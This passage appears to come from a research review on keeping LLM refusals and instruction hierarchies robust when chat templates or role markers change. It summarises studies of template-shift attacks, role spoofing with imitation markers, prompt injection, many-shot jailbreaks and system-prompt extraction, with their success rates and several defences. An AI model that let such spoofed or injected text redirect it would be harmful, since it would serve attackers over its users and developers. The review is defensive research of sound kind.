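The original Llama-2 complied with harmful requests about eleven times as often in the minimal template as in the canonical one. The repaired model's compliance rate was within about a point of the original's in all three templates. ROPD therefore restored the original model's refusal behavior almost exactly, including its higher compliance in the minimal template.

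Guo and colleagues interpret the repaired model's 19.7% differently, as a rebound that occurs when a malicious user changes the system prompt and as a limitation of every repair method they tried. But for ROPD, nearly all of the rise was already there before the attack. SSRD and RESTA also came fairly close to the original in the minimal template, at 22.3% and 24.1%. Soft-SFT and rollback repaired less of the damage, at 36.4% and 42.3%.

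The system prompt is also unlikely to explain the original Llama-2's gap. Gong and colleagues found that this model's ASR was 2% with no system prompt and 0% with the default prompt or any of three adversarial ones. Their test used only 50 requests and a different judge, but a 17-point effect would probably have shown up. The missing chat markers are a more likely cause.

Gemma-2 is the strongest counterexample to the premise. It refused reliably in the minimal and canonical templates but answered half the harmful requests in the custom one.

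One Gemma-2 result is also puzzling. When the attack, repair and test all used the custom template, ROPD reduced the ASR to 9.3%, far below the 49.9% of the original model that served as its safety teacher. A perfect copy of that teacher would have stayed near 50%. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this result, but if the original model gave similar probabilities to complying and refusing, small copying errors could have turned many replies into refusals.

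### What the student can inherit

Apart from that result, a student is unlikely to refuse much more often than its teacher does in the same template. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when the teacher is a copy of the student with a safety prompt, the student can't become safer than the prompted copy. In ROPD's minimal-template repairs, Llama-2 learns from a teacher that complies with 18.6% of harmful requests.

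The teacher's input can differ from the student's, though. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and added a safety context to only the teacher's input. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's own replies. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed replies, especially in small models.

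The same idea could work for templates. The original Llama-2 could receive each harmful request in its canonical template, where its attack success rate is 1.7%, while the student received the request in the minimal one. Both models would score the same reply, so their probabilities could still be compared token by token. The student would then have a safer target than the original model's behaviour in the minimal template. Guo and colleagues always gave both models the same template.

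Training on the student's own replies may also make the repair last longer. Shang and colleagues distilled an ordinary 1.7B model from SafeLM, a teacher with safety data throughout its pretraining. The student's average ASR was at first below 0.5%, whether it learned from its own replies or the teacher's. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the ASR was 5.16% for the student trained on its own replies and 15.47% for the one trained on the teacher's. It was 15.82% for a student that also trained on its own replies but had a teacher whose safety came only from post-training.

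The published version of ROPD has neither advantage. It trains on stored examples, and its teachers are ordinary chat models such as Llama-2, which got its safety training after pretraining. A model repaired this way might lose its refusals again during later harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

The original model is still a better reference than a generic set of safe replies. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless mathematics data raised its attack success rate from 2% to 10%. Training on 1,000 safe replies from another dataset then raised the rate to about 61%, while SSRD, which uses the original model as its reference, brought it back to 2%.

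In every repair that Guo and colleagues report, all the data is in a single template, whereas the consistency losses in DeShortcut-Align use two versions of an example. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's template can still train on both the minimal and the canonical templates. A combined repair would have covered two of the three possible attacks directly and left the custom template as a held-out test. The data would also need harmless requests in each template to limit over-refusal. Repairing Gemma-2 in one template took 15.7 minutes, so a repair with three times as much data should take less than an hour.

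## Varied prompt formats in ordinary instruction tuning

When a model becomes less helpful after training on refusals in several formats, the cause could be the refusals or the variety of formats. Studies of ordinary tasks help separate the two because they vary the format of questions that a model should always answer. Most of these studies change the words and punctuation around a task but not the chat template's special tokens, which limits what they can show about format augmentation.

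### How far formatting moves accuracy

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning. Each field of a prompt has the form

f(d) ⊕ s ⊕ t

where d is a label such as "Passage", f sets its capitalisation, s is a separator such as a colon, and t is the text itself. Another string, such as a line break, joins the fields, and further rules cover the numbering of answer options. The same passage can therefore follow "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -".

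The team drew 10 formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between a model's accuracy in its best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the format could reverse a comparison between two models.

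Larger models from 2024 and 2025 were much steadier. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, measured average spreads of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Some small models have also become steadier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, gives standard deviations between prompts of 0.4 to 0.8 points on four benchmarks. A standard deviation is smaller than a spread, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the spreads above.

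Much of the measured sensitivity to prompt format comes from how models write their answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five prompt wrappers on seven tasks and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could parse the reply. Seleznyov and colleagues similarly found that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points across formats when the model wrote out an answer, but only 1.5 when they took the most probable of the allowed options. Training on varied formats may therefore raise scores partly by teaching a model to reply in the expected form.

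### Hundreds of wordings for one task

In *PAFT* (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested varied prompts with training data that contained no refusals. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, some based on human examples and some not, and kept 400 prompts for training and 50 for testing. Each prompt supplies the wording around a question, such as an instruction to read an article and reply with one letter.

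They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with LoRA on 20,000 examples for three epochs. By default, the software picked a prompt at random, used it for four training steps and then picked another. The comparison models had the same amount of training but only one prompt each. The table gives mean accuracy over the 50 test prompts, with the standard deviation between prompts in parentheses. The ZOPO method searches for the best single prompt.

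| Task | No fine-tuning | One human-written prompt | One prompt chosen by ZOPO | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.36% (9.78) | 92.35% (2.78) | 92.46% (2.43) | 93.83% (1.10) |
| PIQA | 74.68% (6.24) | 77.87% (2.36) | 83.52% (2.23) | 89.07% (0.53) |
| WinoGrande | 45.15% (11.78) | 78.16% (7.97) | 74.75% (3.81) | 81.96% (1.15) |
| RACE, middle school | 71.39% (7.33) | 79.88% (6.32) | 83.50% (5.05) | 87.26% (2.23) |
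| RACE, high school | 67.62% (6.78) | 81.05% (4.45) | 82.36% (4.53) | 85.17% (1.71) |
| Average | 61.24% (8.38) | 81.86% (4.78) | 83.32% (3.61) | 87.46% (1.34) |

Training on varied prompts raised average accuracy by 5.6 points over the human-written prompt and cut the standard deviation by more than two thirds. The paper's headline average is slightly higher, at 87.57%, apparently because it uses the best number of steps per prompt for each task. Ten good prompts were usually enough for strong performance, and adding more helped only a little.

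The held-out prompts were similar to the training prompts. In the appendix, one HellaSwag test prompt repeats a training prompt word for word, and nearly all the prompts list lettered options and end with "Answer:". The test therefore shows that the model can handle new wordings of a familiar layout.

Part of the gain also seems to come from giving answers in a valid form. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 scored 45% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. The single-prompt models also took on average more than four times as long as the PAFT model to complete the tests, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the PAFT model's shorter replies.

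PAFT tested every model only on the 50 held-out prompts. A model trained on a single prompt might match or beat the PAFT model on that prompt, so these results can't show whether prompt variety lowers, maintains or raises accuracy in the standard format.

### The best and worst templates on new tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) provide better evidence about that cost in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained base versions of four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Each training dataset had 4 to 12 usable templates from an existing collection. The table compares training on one template per dataset with training on all of them, using one template in each batch. Scores are ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100.

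| Model | Average template | Best template | Worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 → 56.3 | 61.8 → 64.8 | 30.8 → 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 → 65.3 | 75.3 → 76.0 | 41.6 → 46.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.9 → 53.4 | 62.9 → 63.4 | 21.0 → 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 → 64.5 | 73.0 → 72.3 | 51.9 → 49.3 |

The test tasks had no standard template because the models had not seen them before. The best-scoring template is the closest substitute, since a careful developer would try to choose a good one. Training on varied formats raised the best template's score slightly on three models and lowered it by 0.7 points on the fourth.

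Training on all the templates raised worst-template scores a lot on the two small models but lowered them on Llama-3.1-8B. Every model still scored about 20 to 30 points higher on its best template than on its worst. The extra training steps don't explain the gains, because training the small models on one template for five epochs raised their worst-template scores by only 3 to 5 points.

Seleznyov and colleagues had less success at reducing sensitivity. They fine-tuned eight models on examples with varied punctuation, spacing and capitalisation, then compared them with the original models given two worked examples in each prompt. Fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially but significantly reduced the spread on only one model. The worked examples used the same format as the question, so they already showed the original models how to answer. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned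 on a single format, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of fine-tuning.

Both studies also tested a loss that penalises a model for making different predictions in different formats. This rarely worked better than training on varied formats alone. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, the loss made the Llama models' predictions more consistent on the training tasks but gave no advantage on new ones. A similar loss meant to keep refusals consistent between chat templates would therefore need testing on held-out formats.

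### Mixing and scheduling the formats

Training on different templates can push a model's weights in different directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated each template's gradient, which shows how training on that template would change the weights. For 57% to 64% of the trainable weights, at least two templates had gradients in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled nearly a fifth of their size.

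They recommend using one template per batch to avoid this conflict, but their scores support the advice only weakly. Compared with one template per batch, putting all the templates for an example in the same batch slightly raised both small models' worst-template scores, to 45.2 for Qwen3-0.6B and 37.9 for Llama-3.2-1B, but lowered their best-template scores by 2 to 3 points. The choice of schedule may therefore involve a trade-off between performance on the standard format and on the worst one.

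In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tried to resolve the conflict by merging the gradients so that opposing changes didn't simply cancel. On fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved how much scores on the same example varied between templates, with little loss of overall accuracy. On average, 54% of that variation came from particular combinations of template and example, rather than from templates that were better or worse overall. A model can therefore have the same average score in two formats while getting different questions right. The same could happen with refusals, so a safety test should also count how many individual requests switch between refusal and compliance.

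According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), accuracy in early Nemotron checkpoints varied by as much as 15 points between phrasings of the same questions. NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mix of 25% canonical and 75% varied prompts, and the variation roughly halved. NVIDIA doesn't report a comparison under the canonical prompts alone. In the Nemotron 3 Nano report, Qwen3-30B was about as steady as Nemotron 3 Nano, with average standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.61 points respectively.

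### Varying the templates for tools

Coding agents are a closer parallel to chat templates, because the software that runs them, called a scaffold, expects tool calls in a fixed format. The Qwen team trained a model on tool calls in JSON, XML, Python and other formats. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how they varied the number of tool templates while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software bugs, rose with the number of templates. This is direct evidence that variety can improve ordinary performance, but the team doesn't specify whether the test used a template from training.

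The developers of Olmo 3 had reached the opposite conclusion about tools, preferring a single format for stability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a compromise. Partway through training, the model's developers used all nine combinations of three ways to present tools and three ways to call them. For deployment, they chose Markdown as the default way to present tools because it used about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON.

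Training an agent on varied formats doesn't always stop it from depending on them. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models in four scaffolds and found that one trained on examples in many formats still depended on the conventions it had learned. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports good transfer across eight configurations and links it to varied tool formats in training, but includes no comparison model trained without that variety. Scaffolds also differ in their instructions and working procedures, so a failure to transfer may not come from the template.

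### From wording to special tokens

Changing the wording of a task doesn't change the chat template's role markers or assistant header. A model trained as in PAFT could still rely on them to refuse, as Leong and colleagues described, so its success with new wordings doesn't predict safer behaviour under a different chat template.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) replaced the chat template with simple "Question" and "Answer" labels in both training and testing, and the model still gave coherent replies. When the study ran the instruction and response together with no template, the replies became incoherent, and a spelling score fell from 0.786 to 0.070. The study tested unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, so the drop may be different for ordinary prompts. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn from many kinds of marker but needs some sign of where the request ends.

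Leaving out the canonical template altogether can damage a chat model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first fine-tuned chat models on factual sentences without a template, which badly weakened their ability to follow instructions. The paper then put every sentence in a user message to keep the models used to their template. This is a reason to keep canonical examples in the mix, but it isn't evidence against adding other formats.

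A tuned model can sometimes answer well without the special tokens. *The Price of Format* (2025) compared prompt formats on AlpacaEval and found that a plain natural instruction gave better results than the full chat template. For each question, a reward model chose the best of 32 replies. This favours formats that produce more varied replies, so a user who gets only one reply might see no improvement.

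The evidence on lost performance probably applies to safety fine-tuning better than the evidence on robustness. Sadrieh and Štefánik found little or no drop in performance under the best template when the training data contained no refusals. This makes repeated refusal training a more likely explanation than varied formats for the lower helpfulness scores in the Vicuna experiment. However, their tests mostly required short answers, and they didn't remove or swap role markers. A more direct test would train a chat model on harmless conversations under several chat templates, then measure instruction following and multi-turn conversation in the canonical template.

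## Keeping roles distinct while varying their markers

Format augmentation teaches a model to give the same reply whatever markers surround a request. But models also use role markers to determine which instructions take priority. Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user, and the user outranks text that a tool has fetched, such as a web page. A model that learns to ignore the markers when it refuses might also ignore them when a user tells it to disregard the developer, or when a web page contains a command.

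### Two aims for the same markers

Developers want a model to be very likely to refuse a harmful request, whatever role it appears in. When harmless instructions conflict, they want the model's choice of which to follow to depend on who gave them. A model can do both. For example, it can refuse to explain bomb-making under any header, and still answer in French when the instruction to do so is in the system message but not when it is on a web page.

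Training on varied role markers may teach a model to ignore roles, because most of the augmented examples in the earlier experiments contain a single request. A model can fit those examples well without learning which role's instructions take priority. Swapping the markers is riskier than using another model's template, which still names the speakers, or plain format, which removes the markers without contradicting them. Training on swapped markers, as with the vision-language models, rewards a model for treating text in the assistant's turn as a user's request.

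Even refusal should depend partly on roles. A moderator might paste in a threatening message and ask whether it breaks a forum's rules. The model then has to distinguish the harmless request from the harmful text it quotes.

### How well models track roles now

Format augmentation has less to damage when models don't track roles mainly by their markers, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this is often the case. They trained linear classifiers on a model's activations for identical web text inside different role markers, so the classes differed only in their markers. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The classifiers gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when it had the right markers, 83% when it had none, and 85% when the whole conversation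 was inside user markers.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found more variation between models. They asked models whether a snippet came from a tool, and tried to fool them with either misleading content or imitation role markers. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. In a separate test of agents, six frontier models followed tool text that posed as a user's instruction at 63% to 104% of the rate at which they followed the same instruction from the real user.

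These results point to a risk in training on other models' templates. A hosted service can stop outsiders from inserting its special tokens, but not from typing similar markers as ordinary text. Another model's markers are often tokenized as ordinary text too, as ChatML's delimiters are in Llama-3's tokenizer. Training on them rewards a model for treating ordinary text as a real turn boundary, which could make it more likely to mistake imitation markers for real ones. The format-augmentation experiments didn't test for this.

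A developer could add examples in which imitation markers appear inside a message and the correct reply ignores them. When Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on several styles of imitation marker, the model also learned to identify the true sender under held-out styles, including an imitation of Qwen's own template, but the training didn't help with misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy under a few styles of imitation marker, to 36.2% at best.

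### Swapping contents instead of markers

Swapping the contents of messages while keeping the markers in place can teach a model to respect roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) exchanged the contents of the system and user messages and changed the correct reply to match.

The researchers first trained Llama-3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user message contained text to process that could also be read as an instruction. For example, one system message asked whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. If the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", the correct reply was "Hypothetical". The trained model resisted many attempts to override the system message. But its replies barely changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, so it had learned to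 obey certain kinds of task regardless of which role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to system prompt extraction from 33% to 96%, and to task hijacking from 33% to 72%.

The model was then found to use another shortcut, treating the text nearest the beginning as authoritative. On one test, putting a few general sentences before the task cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. More augmentation reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues argue that there will always be another shortcut to patch. They prefer to strengthen the role signal.

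The method changes position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence. It adds a gap of 256 or 512 between the last system token and the first user token, which shifts the position IDs of all user tokens. Without the exchanged examples, this raised resistance to prompt extraction from 33% to 62% on Llama-3 and from 70% to 92% on Gemma-2 9B. Training the delimiter tokens' embeddings instead raised it to only 35% and 75%. On an ordinary password-checking task, Llama-3's accuracy was 96% or 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

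### Role embeddings on Llama 3

A more direct approach is to add a vector for the speaker's role to every token. *Role embeddings: making authorship more salient to LLMs* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) tested this idea, which Cem Anil had proposed, against many-shot jailbreaks. In these attacks, the user's message contains a made-up conversation in which an assistant repeatedly misbehaves, and the model continues the pattern.

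The attack gets stronger with the number of examples, n. The negative log-likelihood of the bad reply, which is lower when the reply is more probable, roughly follows

NLL = C · n^(−b)

Ordinary training against the attack raises C but leaves b unchanged, according to earlier work that the post cites. An attacker can then compensate by using more examples. If b is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many. Lowering b helps more. Reducing the NLL to a quarter of its one-example value takes 16 examples when b is 0.5 and 256 when b is 0.25.

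The role vectors were the model's existing embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant". One version added the right vector to each token once, at the input, scaled to 0.8 of the token embedding's length. The other changed each token's activation h at every layer except the last:

h′ = h − (h·r)r + γ‖h‖r − (h·s)s

Here r is the unit vector for the token's role, s is the unit vector for the other role, and γ is 0.5. If r and s are at right angles, this sets the component of h along r to half of h's original length and removes the component along s.

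Without fine-tuning, the input version flattened the curve but also made the correct replies to the attack less probable. Panickssery and Ackerman therefore trained rank-8 LoRA adapters with the role vectors switched on. The roughly 2,000 training examples included correct replies to many-shot attacks, harmless conversations, and number sequences to continue. They trained a control model in the same way but without the role vectors.

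Both versions flattened the curve more than the control training did, and the version that acted at every layer worked better. Control training sometimes made the model more vulnerable to attacks that elicited insults, perhaps because Claude had written both the insults and much of the training data. The post charts the slopes but doesn't state their values, and it reports the probability of predetermined replies rather than an attack success rate.

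One drawback of role vectors in ordinary use was that the model gained less from extra examples when continuing number sequences. Many-shot attacks exploit a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, so some of the protection may come from weakening that ability. The NLL of harmless replies fell, though less than with control training, and samples of the model's writing showed no general loss of quality.

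Panickssery and Ackerman call the work an interim report. They added the role vectors after most of Llama's post-training and suggest that using them from the start of instruction tuning would generalise better. They had not yet tested other jailbreaks, run broader capability tests or searched properly for the best settings. They also warn that a model might learn to subtract the vectors and behave as it did without them.

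### Learned vectors and rotations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already tested a similar design on conflicts between instructions in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE). ISE learns one vector each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output, and adds the matching one to every token at the input. They trained Llama-2 13B on Alpaca and measured how often it resisted instructions hidden in the data. The model resisted 50.60% of the attacks on average with special delimiters alone, and 66.35% with both delimiters and ISE. Its AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 72.67 to 72.13. When the training data already included similar attacks, the model resisted 99.16% with delimiters alone, which left little room for improvement.

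ISE raised the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3 8B by about 4.1 points when the model was trained on instruction-hierarchy data. Its effect on over-refusal depended on the training data. The share of 691 harmless requests that the model answered rose by about 10% with one dataset and fell slightly with the other two. All the tests were single-turn, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues report limited robustness against attacks that adapt to the defence.

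*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, turning (a, b) into (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, and the method learns no new vectors. The team fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. Their separation score is the percentage of extra instructions that a model ignored in the data, counting only those it followed when they appeared among its instructions. Rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models with special delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data. Usefulness changed little on most models.

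Protection against attacks varied more between models. On one set of hidden instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but it fell by 2 points or less on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. To check that the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues gave hidden instructions the same embeddings as real instructions, and the model followed them almost twice as often.

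Zverev and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ISE. For Llama-2 13B on a version of the same test, they measured an ASR of 45.3% without ISE and 44.2% with it, whereas Wu, Zhang and colleagues' results amount to a fall from 49.4% to 33.7%. Zverev and colleagues' baseline had an explanatory prompt as well as delimiters, which may have reduced the benefit of adding ISE.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, added learned role vectors at every layer (AIR) and compared this method with delimiters and instructional segment embedding (ISE) under the same training. All three methods stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a much stronger attack, which uses the model's gradients to optimize the inserted text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains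 a model to prefer one reply to another.

| Model | Training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

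AIR gave the lowest rate in every row, while ISE did worse than delimiters on the smallest model. The training method also mattered. On Llama-3.1, delimiters with DPO came close to AIR with supervised training. AIR usually had little effect on the quality of ordinary replies, but it lowered the supervised Llama-3.1's score by 4.2%. Kariyappa and Suh didn't test multi-turn conversations or complex agents.

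A later method makes the role signal depend on the surrounding text instead of shifting every token in a role by the same amount. In the ablation from *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), this method gave the best protection, and the model still followed instructions well. Delimiters alone helped little. Edelman and colleagues note that several studies of role signals, including the Llama 3 experiment and ISE, didn't test text that imitates special tokens.

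### Who supplies the role information

All these designs rely on the serving software to label each token correctly. An email application can do this because it tracks which text came from an email. Zverev and colleagues assume this kind of system, where nothing written in a document can change the document's label. The detector that Edelman and colleagues propose also needs correct labels, because it compares the true role of each piece of text with the role the model attributes to it, as estimated from the model's activations.

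Someone who downloads the weights controls the labels as well as the template. Ordinary software without ASIDE's rotation would present every token as an instruction. Leaving out the vectors in ISE or AIR would give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The studies don't report whether the models still refuse in these conditions, which format augmentation targets. There is little reason to expect role vectors alone to close the format gap.

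Format augmentation does not help an agent decide whether to follow instructions on a web page. The page arrives inside a correctly marked tool message, and the model has to respect that marker. A developer who needs protection against both altered formats and injected instructions could train refusals with the role vectors present, missing and swapped, but always use correct vectors in examples where instructions conflict, though this combination is untested.

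### Instruction ranking after format augmentation

None of the format-augmentation experiments measured whether the model still ranked instructions correctly afterwards, and no other published study seems to have done so. The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on instruction-hierarchy data. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The team then added an instruction to ignore that restriction, either in the user's message or in the system message.

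| Model | Refusals, override from user | Refusals, override from system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.6 points |

Training meant to teach the model how roles are ranked nearly removed its sensitivity to roles. A test that put overrides only in the user's message would have missed this, because the model refused almost every time both before and after training. The result calls for some caution because a system message that contains both a restriction and its cancellation has no clearly correct reading. The training didn't vary any markers, so it can't show what format augmentation would do.

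A direct test of whether a model keeps roles distinct would use harmless instructions that conflict, such as requests to reply in two different languages, and swap their roles. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) provide a suitable design for agents. They send the same instruction either in its real role or as a labelled line of text, and keep the order of messages fixed. The fixed order matters because a model that obeys whatever comes first can appear to respect the system message.

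Besides the usual control, trained only in the canonical template, the test could include a model trained on varied formats without swapped markers, since swapped markers conflict most directly with the meaning of roles. If the model got worse at ranking instructions by role, a developer could add examples of conflicting instructions in the canonical template. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a reinforcement learning dataset for teaching this ranking, which its creators have already used with frontier models.
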